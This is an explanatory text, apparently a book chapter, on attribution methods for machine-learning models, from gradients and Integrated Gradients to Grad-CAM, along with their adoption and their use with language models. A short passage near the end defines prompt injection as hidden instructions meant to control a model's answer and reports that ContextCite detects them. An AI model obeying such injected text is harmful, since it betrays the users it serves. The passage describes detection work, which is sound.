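When a backward pass reaches a ReLU, it lets the gradient through only if the neuron was active. Two early methods changed this rule to get cleaner pictures. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus passes back only positive values, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided Backpropagation passes a value back only if it is positive and the neuron was active.

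The resulting maps are sharp, but their values are no longer rates of change. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both methods can give zero to a feature that lowers the output, because they discard negative numbers during the calculation. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied Guided Backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

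### Gradient times input

A gradient can be large even when the feature is barely present, so *gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Covert and Lee explain that this product approximates how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant between the feature's current value and zero.

In the small model this gives 6 × 1 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4, the same values as occlusion. The estimate is exact here because f is a straight line in each feature when the other is fixed. Like the occlusion values, these values have the unit of the output but are not shares of it.

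For the function that levels off, gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, so multiplying by the input doesn't solve the saturation problem. It can also make importance values jump suddenly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a neuron that outputs zero until x reaches 10, then rises by one for each unit of x. Just above 10, the output is close to zero, but gradient times input gives x an importance of slightly more than 10. In their tests on simulated DNA, this made weak matches to a pattern look much more important than they were.

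Multiplying by the input creates another problem in images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball correctly. Multiplying also copies edges from the photograph into the map, so a map may look sharp because the photograph is sharp.

### SmoothGrad

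Gradient maps of photographs are usually grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of this grain comes from tiny fluctuations in the derivatives. They changed a photograph gradually, by less than a person could see, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel as it changed. The derivatives changed a lot even though the network's label stayed correct. Such fluctuations are plausible because training rewards correct labels and does not reward smooth derivatives.

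*SmoothGrad* therefore averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ gradient at (x + random noise)

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when the noise was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Eight years earlier, Baehrens and colleagues had suggested a similar average over a small box around the input, to limit the influence of unusual training examples.

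A SmoothGrad value is still a rate of change, averaged over a neighbourhood. In the small model, the values remain 6 and 4 because the gradient is linear and the noise cancels out. SmoothGrad does little about saturation. For the function that levels off at 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to x = 2 puts fewer than one copy in a hundred on the slope, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

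Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by looking at the maps, and they acknowledge that the grain might accurately show what the network uses, in which case smoothing would remove true information. The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, such as by making a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these impossible inputs.

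### Integrated Gradients

*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the input. With a black image as the baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that fade in from black. The formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the bracket in front is how far the feature moved. For the small model, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1):

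| α | Point on the path | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| Average | | 4 | 2 |

Each feature moved by 1, so the values are 4 and 2. They add up to 6, so completeness holds. It holds for every model because, in each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum of every feature's gradient times the distance that feature moved. Adding up all the steps gives the total change, and Integrated Gradients adds up each feature's part separately.

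An Integrated Gradients value is therefore a share of the change in output from the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of these values their meaning. It also makes it possible to add up the values in a group of inputs to get the group's share of a prediction, which plain gradients do not allow. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target, and found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 percent of one prediction, while all other pairs accounted for −3 percent.

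The method also handles saturation. As x moves from 0 to 2 in the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the importance value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over equal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5 percent of the integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking whether the values add up to the change in the output, and using more steps if they don't. With their formula, 10 steps give 4.2 and 2.2 for the small model, a total of 6.4 instead of 6. With 20 steps the total is 6.2, which is within 5 percent.

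#### Why a straight line?

Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. A path that changes one feature at a time gives the same credits as the Shapley calculation does for that order of features. For the small model, these are 2 and 4 in one order and 6 and 0 in the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman's proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, additivity extended to weighted sums of models, and the requirement that the values depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it.

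The straight line is provably the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal importance. Shapley values also do this, but they average over many paths.

Both methods give 4 and 2 for the small model because it is a straight line in each feature separately. They can disagree on other functions, such as min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. The Shapley values are one half each, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. Both answers add up to 1, so completeness doesn't determine which to prefer. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give everything to one input, since both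 are relevant to finding the minimum.

Cost favours the straight line. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following a single Shapley order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients needs many backward passes to divide the output among the input features. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) and *DeepLIFT* do this in one pass by dividing the output again at every layer.

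*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) splits the network's output among the neurons of the last hidden layer. Each neuron then splits its portion, called its *relevance*, among the neurons that feed into it, and so on down to the pixels. A neuron must pass on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total is the same in every layer and the relevances of the pixels add up to the output.

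This conservation rule does not determine how a neuron should split its relevance, and Bach and colleagues show that a poor split can satisfy it. In the loan example, the contributions were +4 from job tenure and −9 from missed payments. Splitting their total of −5 in proportion to absolute size would give about −1.5 to job tenure and −3.5 to missed payments. These shares add up to the right total, but they wrongly suggest that job tenure lowered the score.

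A more sensible rule keeps the signs. Neuron k passes to neuron i the relevance

Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. In words, each neuron receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the sum.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both a baseline and the input and records how much each neuron's activation changes. For each ReLU, it computes a *multiplier*, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input, which replaces the gradient in the backward pass. Because the multiplier measures the whole change rather than the slope at one point, it does not vanish when the function has levelled off. The final values add up to the change in the network's output.

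#### Two networks with the same function

Both methods look at a network's intermediate steps, so their values can depend on how the network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two give the same output for every possible input. At (3, 1) the output is 1.

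In network A, the output neuron receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 2 without the constant. LRP therefore assigns 3/2 of the output to x₁ and −1/2 of it to x₂. Network B subtracts the constant from x₁ before the output neuron, so that neuron receives 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and these are also their relevances.

DeepLIFT gives the same values. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the sum inside the output ReLU of network A goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is one half. The values are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. In network B, the multipliers are two thirds for the first ReLU and 1 for the others, so the values are 3 × ⅔ = 2 and −1.

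| Method | Kind of value | Network A (x₁, x₂) | Network B (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | Estimated effect of removal | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the output | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| LRP | Share of the output | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT | Share of the output | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect, because training could produce either network by chance and a user would get different explanations for identical behaviour. The objection is strong if the explanation is meant to describe what the model does, but weaker if it is meant to describe how a particular network reaches its output, since A and B take different steps.

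For LRP, the difference comes entirely from the constant. If the constant also receives its share of the relevance, the features get 3 and −1 in both networks and the constant gets −1, so the features' values alone no longer add up to the output. These feature values are the same as those of gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP always equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs.

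#### Choosing a rule

LRP is a family of rules, and users often combine several. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses one rule for the final layer of a network that classifies tissue images and another for the convolutional layers below it. The rule for the final layer adds a small number ε to the denominator's absolute value. This keeps the shares from becoming very large when the denominator is close to zero, but it loses some relevance. With ε = 1, network A would give x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of −⅓, for a total of ⅔ instead of 1.

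DeepLIFT also has more than one rule. The version above, called Rescale, gives the whole output of min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller number, as Integrated Gradients does. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately, averages over the order in which they are added, and gives each number half of the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits. They used each method's values to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, and erased them to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the network's scores the most. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network.

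Neither LRP nor DeepLIFT has an obvious rule for multiplying two features, as in the term 4x₁x₂. If software treats the multiplication with ordinary gradients, both methods give 6 and 4 for the small model, and completeness fails. Ancona and colleagues found the same problem in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and multiply activations. On simpler networks, they found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well and ran much faster.

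### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. Each detector produces an *activation map*, a grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its detectors respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its grids still preserve where they are. The method has four steps:

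1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every activation map.
2. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative cells to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose the layer has two maps, each 2 by 2 cells. The average gradient is 0.5 for the first map, so its pattern raises the class score, and −1 for the second, so its pattern lowers the score.

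| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strongest effect in the image is the evidence against the class at the top right, but the finished map shows nothing there. A viewer can't distinguish this cell from one that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other objects, and because keeping them makes the map worse at locating the target object. They also describe a map made by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would show 3 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere.

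A Grad-CAM value is a location score showing where the network found patterns that raise the class score. It is not a rate of change for any pixel or a share of the output. Covert and Lee compare the method to gradient times input on a hidden layer. The weighted sum adds up to the class score only when the network averages each activation map and combines the averages with fixed weights and no constant. If the example came from such a network, its class score would be −2.5, but the finished map would add up to +1.5.

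Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images. The average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Guided Backpropagation, it was 0.168. Grad-CAM was closer to occlusion, but its values are clearly no substitute for measuring what happens when a region is hidden.

The maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a common image network, the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide photograph. The map can show where the cat is but not whether its stripes or its ears mattered. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map, so it also loses the negative numbers that Guided Backpropagation discards.

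#### When averaging misplaces the evidence

Averaging the gradients in step 2 can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. Suppose the average of 0.5 for the first map comes from a gradient of 2 at the top left and 0 in the other three cells. The class score then does not depend on the bottom right cell, but Grad-CAM still makes it the brightest because the pattern is strongest there.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding the maps together. In the example, the top left cell would get 2 × 1 = 2 and the bottom right cell 0 × 2 = 0. *Through the Static* (2025) uses the same formula to explain networks that classify malware from pictures of the files.

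### Vision transformers

Many recent image networks are *vision transformers*, which have no convolutional layers of this kind. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer then mixes information between patches, using weights it computes from the image. This mixing is called attention, and some users display the attention weights directly as a map.

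Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on a vision transformer without changes because they only require derivatives. Grad-CAM needs a grid, which software can rebuild by putting the patches back in their original positions. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph 224 pixels wide again gives 14 by 14 cells. However, each cell corresponds less closely to its place in the image, because attention can bring in information from any other patch.

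Covert and Lee note that relevance propagation needs new rules for attention. Attention multiplies one computed quantity by another, so the relevance has to be divided between two factors, as with the term 4x₁x₂. One rule treats one factor as a fixed weight and gives all the relevance to the other. If x₂ is the fixed weight, the small model's values are 6 and 0. Another rule splits the relevance equally, which gives 4 and 2. Extensions of LRP to transformers have used both rules. Both preserve the total, so you can't tell from the sum of the values which one the software applied.

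## Why did this form of explanation spread?

The main ideas behind feature importance are older than its popularity. Breiman published permutation importance in 2001, Baehrens and colleagues explained single predictions with gradients in 2009, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko did so with Shapley values in 2010. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues followed in 2013, LIME in 2016, and SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in 2017. Shapley explanations of single predictions existed for seven years before SHAP made them popular, so the idea alone can't explain why they spread when they did.

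### How common it became

Nauta and colleagues traced the growth of explanation research at twelve large computer science conferences. They searched the titles of papers from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain", "explanation" and "interpretable", and kept 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a model. Only 5 of these date from 2014 and 3 from 2015, but the yearly number rose steadily from 2016, with a jump in 2018. Of these papers, 312 introduced a new method, and feature importance was the most common type of explanation among them.

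The search probably missed much of the early work on feature importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, on Integrated Gradients, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, on DeepLIFT, both appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2017, but neither title contains any of the search words. However, the conferences also grew during these years, so part of the increase reflects more papers on every topic.

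Reviews of applied research give a better idea of which methods people choose. In one set of 44 journal articles that explained predictions in various fields, 35 used SHAP. LIME came second, followed by partial dependence plots (which plot a model's average output against the value of one feature) and permutation importance. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 articles from 2021 to early 2024, on subjects including cancer diagnosis, groundwater quality and the nitrogen needs of rice. SHAP and LIME are the most common methods there too.

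*Explainable AI in healthcare*, an April 2026 review by Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, found that 21 of 36 studies used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM and about 11 used LIME. Many studies used more than one.

The most detailed counts come from *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a May 2026 review by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues. It covers 371 cancer imaging studies from 2017 to 2024, more than half of them from 2024.

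| Approach | Studies | Share of all 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation only | 305 | 82.2% |
| – visual maps | 163 | 43.9% |
| – feature relevance, such as SHAP | 111 | 29.9% |
| – text, examples, simpler models or a combination | 31 | 8.4% |
| Interpretable model plus post-hoc explanation | 45 | 12.1% |
| Interpretable model only | 21 | 5.7% |

Visual maps and feature relevance together account for 274 studies, about nine in ten of those that used only post-hoc explanations. Of the 163 studies with visual maps, 73 used Grad-CAM or a closely related method. Fotopoulos and colleagues also report that SHAP caught up with Grad-CAM over time and overtook it in some years.

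All these reviews included only articles that explained a model. The reviews show what researchers use when they explain a model, but not how often anyone explains one or what companies do with models they never publish.

### Simplicity

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) links SHAP's growing popularity to its ability to explain predictions in terms of the original features. A lender already has names for the columns in its table, so a bar chart of their importance requires no new vocabulary. The format is also compact, since each prediction gives one chart or picture that fits on a slide or in an article.

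According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, researchers use saliency maps in radiology because the maps are intuitive and show a location in the scan. Researchers usually aim to compare the highlighted region with the region a radiologist would look at, hoping that agreement will give doctors more confidence in the network.

However, a simple format can still be hard to understand. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meza Martínez and colleagues showed SHAP explanations of credit decisions to people without expertise. The participants found the explanations complex and hard to understand, mainly because of the way SHAP handled probabilities, but informative once they understood them.

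Bodria and colleagues think feature importance suits experts who know what each feature means, and that most other people would do better with rules, typical examples or counterfactuals. They have similar doubts about saliency maps, because people don't think in pixels. Lin and Fukuyama warn that even analysts have no universal procedure for reading SHAP values, because how to interpret them depends on the model.

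Simplicity is a good explanation for why developers and researchers adopted feature importance values and saliency maps, but a weaker explanation for why anyone would give them to a loan applicant or a patient.

### Flexibility

The same kind of output works for very different data. Bodria and colleagues list SHAP, LIME and LRP as suitable for any kind of data. By contrast, they list all 16 rule-based methods in their catalogue for tables as suitable for tables only, although they describe how to adapt one of them, Anchor, to text. Four methods that score concepts, such as how much stripes matter to the label "zebra", are for images only.

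Importance values spread because they can be computed for any feature that someone can remove, change or take a derivative with respect to, which is equally possible for a pixel, a word or a moment in a recording. Rules need features that keep the same meaning from one input to the next. A rule such as "fewer than six years in the job" makes sense because the column has the same meaning for every applicant, but a rule about the brightness of the 5,000th pixel would not carry over to the next photograph. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe rehabilitation studies that apply a one-dimensional version of Grad-CAM to movement data, to find where a patient's gait deviates or where one movement compensates for another. People now also compute importance values for language models that generate text.

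The format also works with many kinds of model. Bodria and colleagues list five versions of SHAP in its software, one for any model and the others for particular kinds, such as linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. A researcher can replace a random forest with a neural network and keep the same chart. Researchers can also turn the values for single predictions into a global explanation, usually by averaging their magnitudes over a dataset.

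Although the format is flexible, researchers have not settled on one method for every use. In the healthcare studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, imaging researchers mostly used heat maps, especially Grad-CAM, while those working on diagnosis and rehabilitation mostly used SHAP and LIME.

The choice of method also varies with the kind of scan. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 19 of 46 studies on mammography used Grad-CAM and 3 used SHAP. Among 139 studies on computed tomography (CT), 29 used Grad-CAM and 50 used SHAP. A likely reason is that many CT studies first turn the scan into a table of measurements, such as a tumour's size and texture, then train a model on the table.

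### Cost

In 2021, Bodria and colleagues measured how long different methods took to explain a prediction by VGG-16, an image network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The times are rough:

| Method | Output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel map | 0.8 |
| LRP | Pixel map | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | Pixel map | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel map | 5 |
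| LIME | Map of image regions | 50 |
| TCAV | Concept scores | 300 |

Current hardware is much faster, so the ratios are more useful than the times. At these speeds, maps for 10,000 photographs would take about 42 minutes with Grad-CAM and almost six days with LIME. TCAV also requires someone to choose each concept and collect pictures of it. Methods that generate altered or typical images were slower still. On small pictures of handwritten digits, two of them took about 580 and 2,000 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for Grad-CAM.

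Tabular data show a similar pattern, with an exception. For a tree ensemble that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, an explanation took about 0.1 seconds with LIME and 0.2 with SHAP. Anchor and LORE, which produce rules, took 5 and 50 seconds. But DALEX, a software package that also produces importance values, took 108 seconds. Importance values are not always quick to compute, so speed helps to explain only the success of particular methods.

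Computation time may also explain part of the delay between 2010 and 2017, since the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko was slow for predictions with many features. TreeSHAP later solved this problem for tree ensembles, which are among the most common models for tabular data. SHAP can still be slow for other models, and *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes it as computationally demanding, so people have accepted slower computation where they saw other advantages.

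### Software

If a published method has no ready-made code, anyone who wants to use it has to write and test the code first. Bodria and colleagues describe seven popular Python toolkits for explanation and mention importance methods in at least five of them. Captum, a library for neural networks built with the PyTorch framework, includes Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP. The What-If Tool offers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad through a visual interface that requires no programming. By contrast, Bodria and colleagues found no code for some interesting post-hoc methods that use typical examples as explanations for tabular data.

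Researchers may choose a method more for its availability than for any special property. *Can we Agree?* (2023), which compares the explanations of different models for the same data, gives ease of use, widespread adoption, and better axioms than its counterpart as reasons for choosing SHAP. It adds that the proposed comparison would have worked with any other explanation framework. One article doesn't establish what most researchers think, but if people choose a method because others use it, a method that is popular early can become more popular without any new evidence that it is good.

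### Legal demands for reasons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, has clauses on automated decisions. Bodria and colleagues (2021) describe these clauses as creating a right to a meaningful explanation of the logic involved. They say that lawyers disagree about the clauses, but count them among the reasons so many new explanation methods appeared.

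The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems for cancer diagnosis as high-risk. Fotopoulos and colleagues explain that the Act requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They consider it an open question whether current systems can meet this requirement.

These laws came too late to have started the trend. LIME and SHAP appeared before the GDPR took effect, and Grad-CAM was common in cancer imaging before the AI Act. The jump in conference papers in 2018 coincided with the GDPR, but it also came a year after SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so the timing fits either cause.

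A legal duty to explain a decision also doesn't favour importance values over other formats. For the loan applicant who scored 8 and needed 10, "with three missed payments, you would have got the loan" is at least as meaningful as a contribution of −9. A ranked list of features does resemble the main reasons that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. But on the whole, organisations want some kind of explanation because of the law, and so often choose importance values because they are easy to produce.

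Legal pressure can also reward explanations produced mainly for compliance. Fotopoulos and colleagues say that developers may add them to satisfy documentation requirements rather than to meet doctors' needs, and warn that explainability could become a "checkbox" feature.

### Ease of production and proven value

A critic could argue that importance values spread because they are easy to produce, and that nobody had to show that they work. An explanation can be simple, flexible, quick to compute and available in a software library without being correct or useful. Tests of these explanations give the objection a lot of support.

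Nauta and colleagues studied 312 conference papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33 percent offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing. Another 58 percent included some quantitative test, and 22 percent included a study with users. Only about a quarter of the user studies, or about 5 percent of all the papers, involved experts in the field. Testing improved between 2016 and 2020, as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell. But coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or expect, was one of the two properties tested most often, and an explanation can score well on it while misrepresenting the model.

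Applied research has tested less. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that most of its 512 articles relied on anecdotal evidence or expert opinion. In cancer imaging, Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 178 of 371 studies, or 48 percent, did not report any validation of their explanations. The other 193 divide as follows, with a small overlap:

- 104 relied on experts or users.
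- 74 combined several methods, most often expert feedback with some other check.
- 10 used quantitative metrics alone.
- 8 compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge.

Even the 10 studies with quantitative metrics are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of those metrics measured the quality of the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

Expert opinion has a different weakness, which is that the experts mostly judged whether an explanation matched the way doctors reason. Aravindkumar and colleagues recount a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which networks trained to detect pneumonia recognised hospital-specific metal markers in the X-rays and used them as a clue to how common the disease was at each hospital. An accurate map for such a network would highlight the marker, but a radiologist who graded maps on whether they made medical sense would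 rate it lower than a map that wrongly highlighted the lungs.

People who analyse the values are often careless too. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, looked at recent articles that used SHAP and found that in many of them, researchers chose a few "important" features subjectively and read the plots by eye, without testing for statistical significance. This fits the objection, since a library that draws a chart in one line of code lets people skip the statistics.

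*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that researchers prefer SHAP for its mathematical guarantees and its stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. These are substantive reasons, but the guarantees concern how to divide an output among features, and a fair division may still not help the person who reads it.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Bodria and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on three models for each of two datasets. SHAP was more stable for all three models on the income data, but on the German credit data it was slightly less stable than LIME for one model and clearly less stable for the other two. The results also varied a lot between individual records. Stability is therefore a reason to prefer SHAP on some datasets, and researchers would have to check whether this holds for their own.

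A second reply is that the explanations have sometimes been useful. LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", and an accurate saliency map could reveal that a network relies on hospital markers. These cases don't establish how often the explanations help. An early experiment, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), found no significant benefit from SHAP explanations for people judging a model's alerts.

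The objection is right that most users adopted importance values before anyone had shown that they work for the purpose at hand. But an untested explanation may still be a good one, and how much the missing tests matter depends on the use. A developer who looks for bugs can compute a map in a second, follow up anything odd with a direct experiment, and lose little if the map was misleading. Ease of production is a good reason to use a map for debugging, but a poor reason to rely on one for a diagnosis, where a doctor may have no way to check it. Most of the work in cancer imaging has not yet reached that stage, as only 45 of the 371 studies reported that the model was part of a decision support system.

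## How are importance values used with large language models?

A large language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token answer comes from 200 predictions, each based on the prompt and the tokens already written. Before computing importance values, the user has to choose which number to explain and which pieces of text should receive values.

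### Choosing the output and the units

For a single token, the number to explain is usually its logit or the logarithm of its probability. The log-probability of a longer passage is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the passage has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02.

Importance values for a whole answer can mix different kinds of influence. Suppose a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". An instruction to reply in full sentences makes the first five words more likely, while an encyclopedia entry in the prompt makes "Canberra" more likely. Both would get high values for the whole answer, but only the entry would get a high value for the last word. To study a choice between two words, researchers can compute importance values for the difference between the words' logits, which cancels out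 anything that raises both equally.

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) applies gradient times input to only the first six tokens of each answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to see whether the model's safety decisions depend more on the question or on background details. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the paper adds up the products for these numbers to get one value per token.

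Methods can assign importance values to tokens, sentences or whole documents. Tokens give the most detail, but deleting one often leaves broken text, and the model's output on broken text may mean little. Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text and takes fewer runs of the model, but the sentence's value doesn't show which word mattered. The values also depend on what replaces the removed text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses occlusion with a padding token, a filler that normally makes texts equally long, while other methods delete the text.

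Occlusion, gradients and Shapley values all work for generated text as they do for the outputs of other models, once someone has chosen the output to explain and the units to score.

### Scoring parts of the prompt

People often give a language model articles or search results along with a question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced *context attribution*, which scores the parts of this material by how much they led the model to produce a particular statement. Their method resembles LIME and usually scores sentences:

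1. Generate an answer from the full material and select a statement in it.
2. Make copies of the material, each with a random selection of sentences deleted.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would produce the same statement after the same question and the same beginning of the answer.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
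5. Fit a linear formula with one weight per sentence. These weights are the importance values.

If vᵢ is 1 when a copy contains sentence i and 0 when it doesn't, the fit minimises

Σ (log-odds − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the copies and b is a constant. The last term is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. This makes sense because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Without a penalty, 32 measurements could not determine 98 separate weights.

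Unlike LIME, the method gives every copy the same weight. The values therefore describe what a sentence adds when about half of the others are missing, which can differ from what it adds to the full text. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model produces the statement with probability 0.9 if it sees either of them and 0.1 if it sees neither. Using all four combinations and no penalty gives these results:

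| Sentence A | Sentence B | Log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| kept | deleted | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| deleted | kept | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| deleted | deleted | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Each sentence gets a value of 2.2. Deleting one sentence at a time would have given both a value of zero, as in the "1 OR 1" example. However, the limits of using one number per feature also apply to language models. For example, a reader can't tell from two values of 2.2 that either sentence would have been enough on its own.

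Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions and wrote summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the statement fell. With only 32 copies, the method did at least as well as attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time.

A sentence with a high value influenced the statement but may not support it. If a model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, the sentence should get a high value, although citing it as support would be wrong. Because the values measure influence, they are useful for finding *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to control the model's answer. In tests with two kinds of attack, the injected text had the highest value more than 95 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B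 was also more accurate at checking its own answers when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole text.

### Influence through earlier output

A prompt can affect an answer through text that the model writes in between. Suppose a model copies a price from the prompt into its working, then uses the copy to calculate a total. The original price may then affect the total almost entirely through the copy. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that many methods miss this indirect effect because they add up only the prompt's direct effects on each generated token.

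Their method also computes values for earlier generated tokens and passes these back to the prompt. If the total depends 80 percent on the copied price and 20 percent on a tax rate in the prompt, and the copy depends only on the original price, then the original price gets 0.8 and the tax rate 0.2. For this to work, Walker and Ewetz set negative values to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each token add up to 1. The results are therefore shares of the positive influence, and don't show which parts of the prompt made the output less likely or whether the prompt as a whole had a strong effect. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method improved the accuracy of existing methods by up to 40 percent on average. *Tokengeist* (2026) similarly traces influence across several turns of a conversation, and can use either attention or ContextCite to score each turn.

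#### Reasoning models

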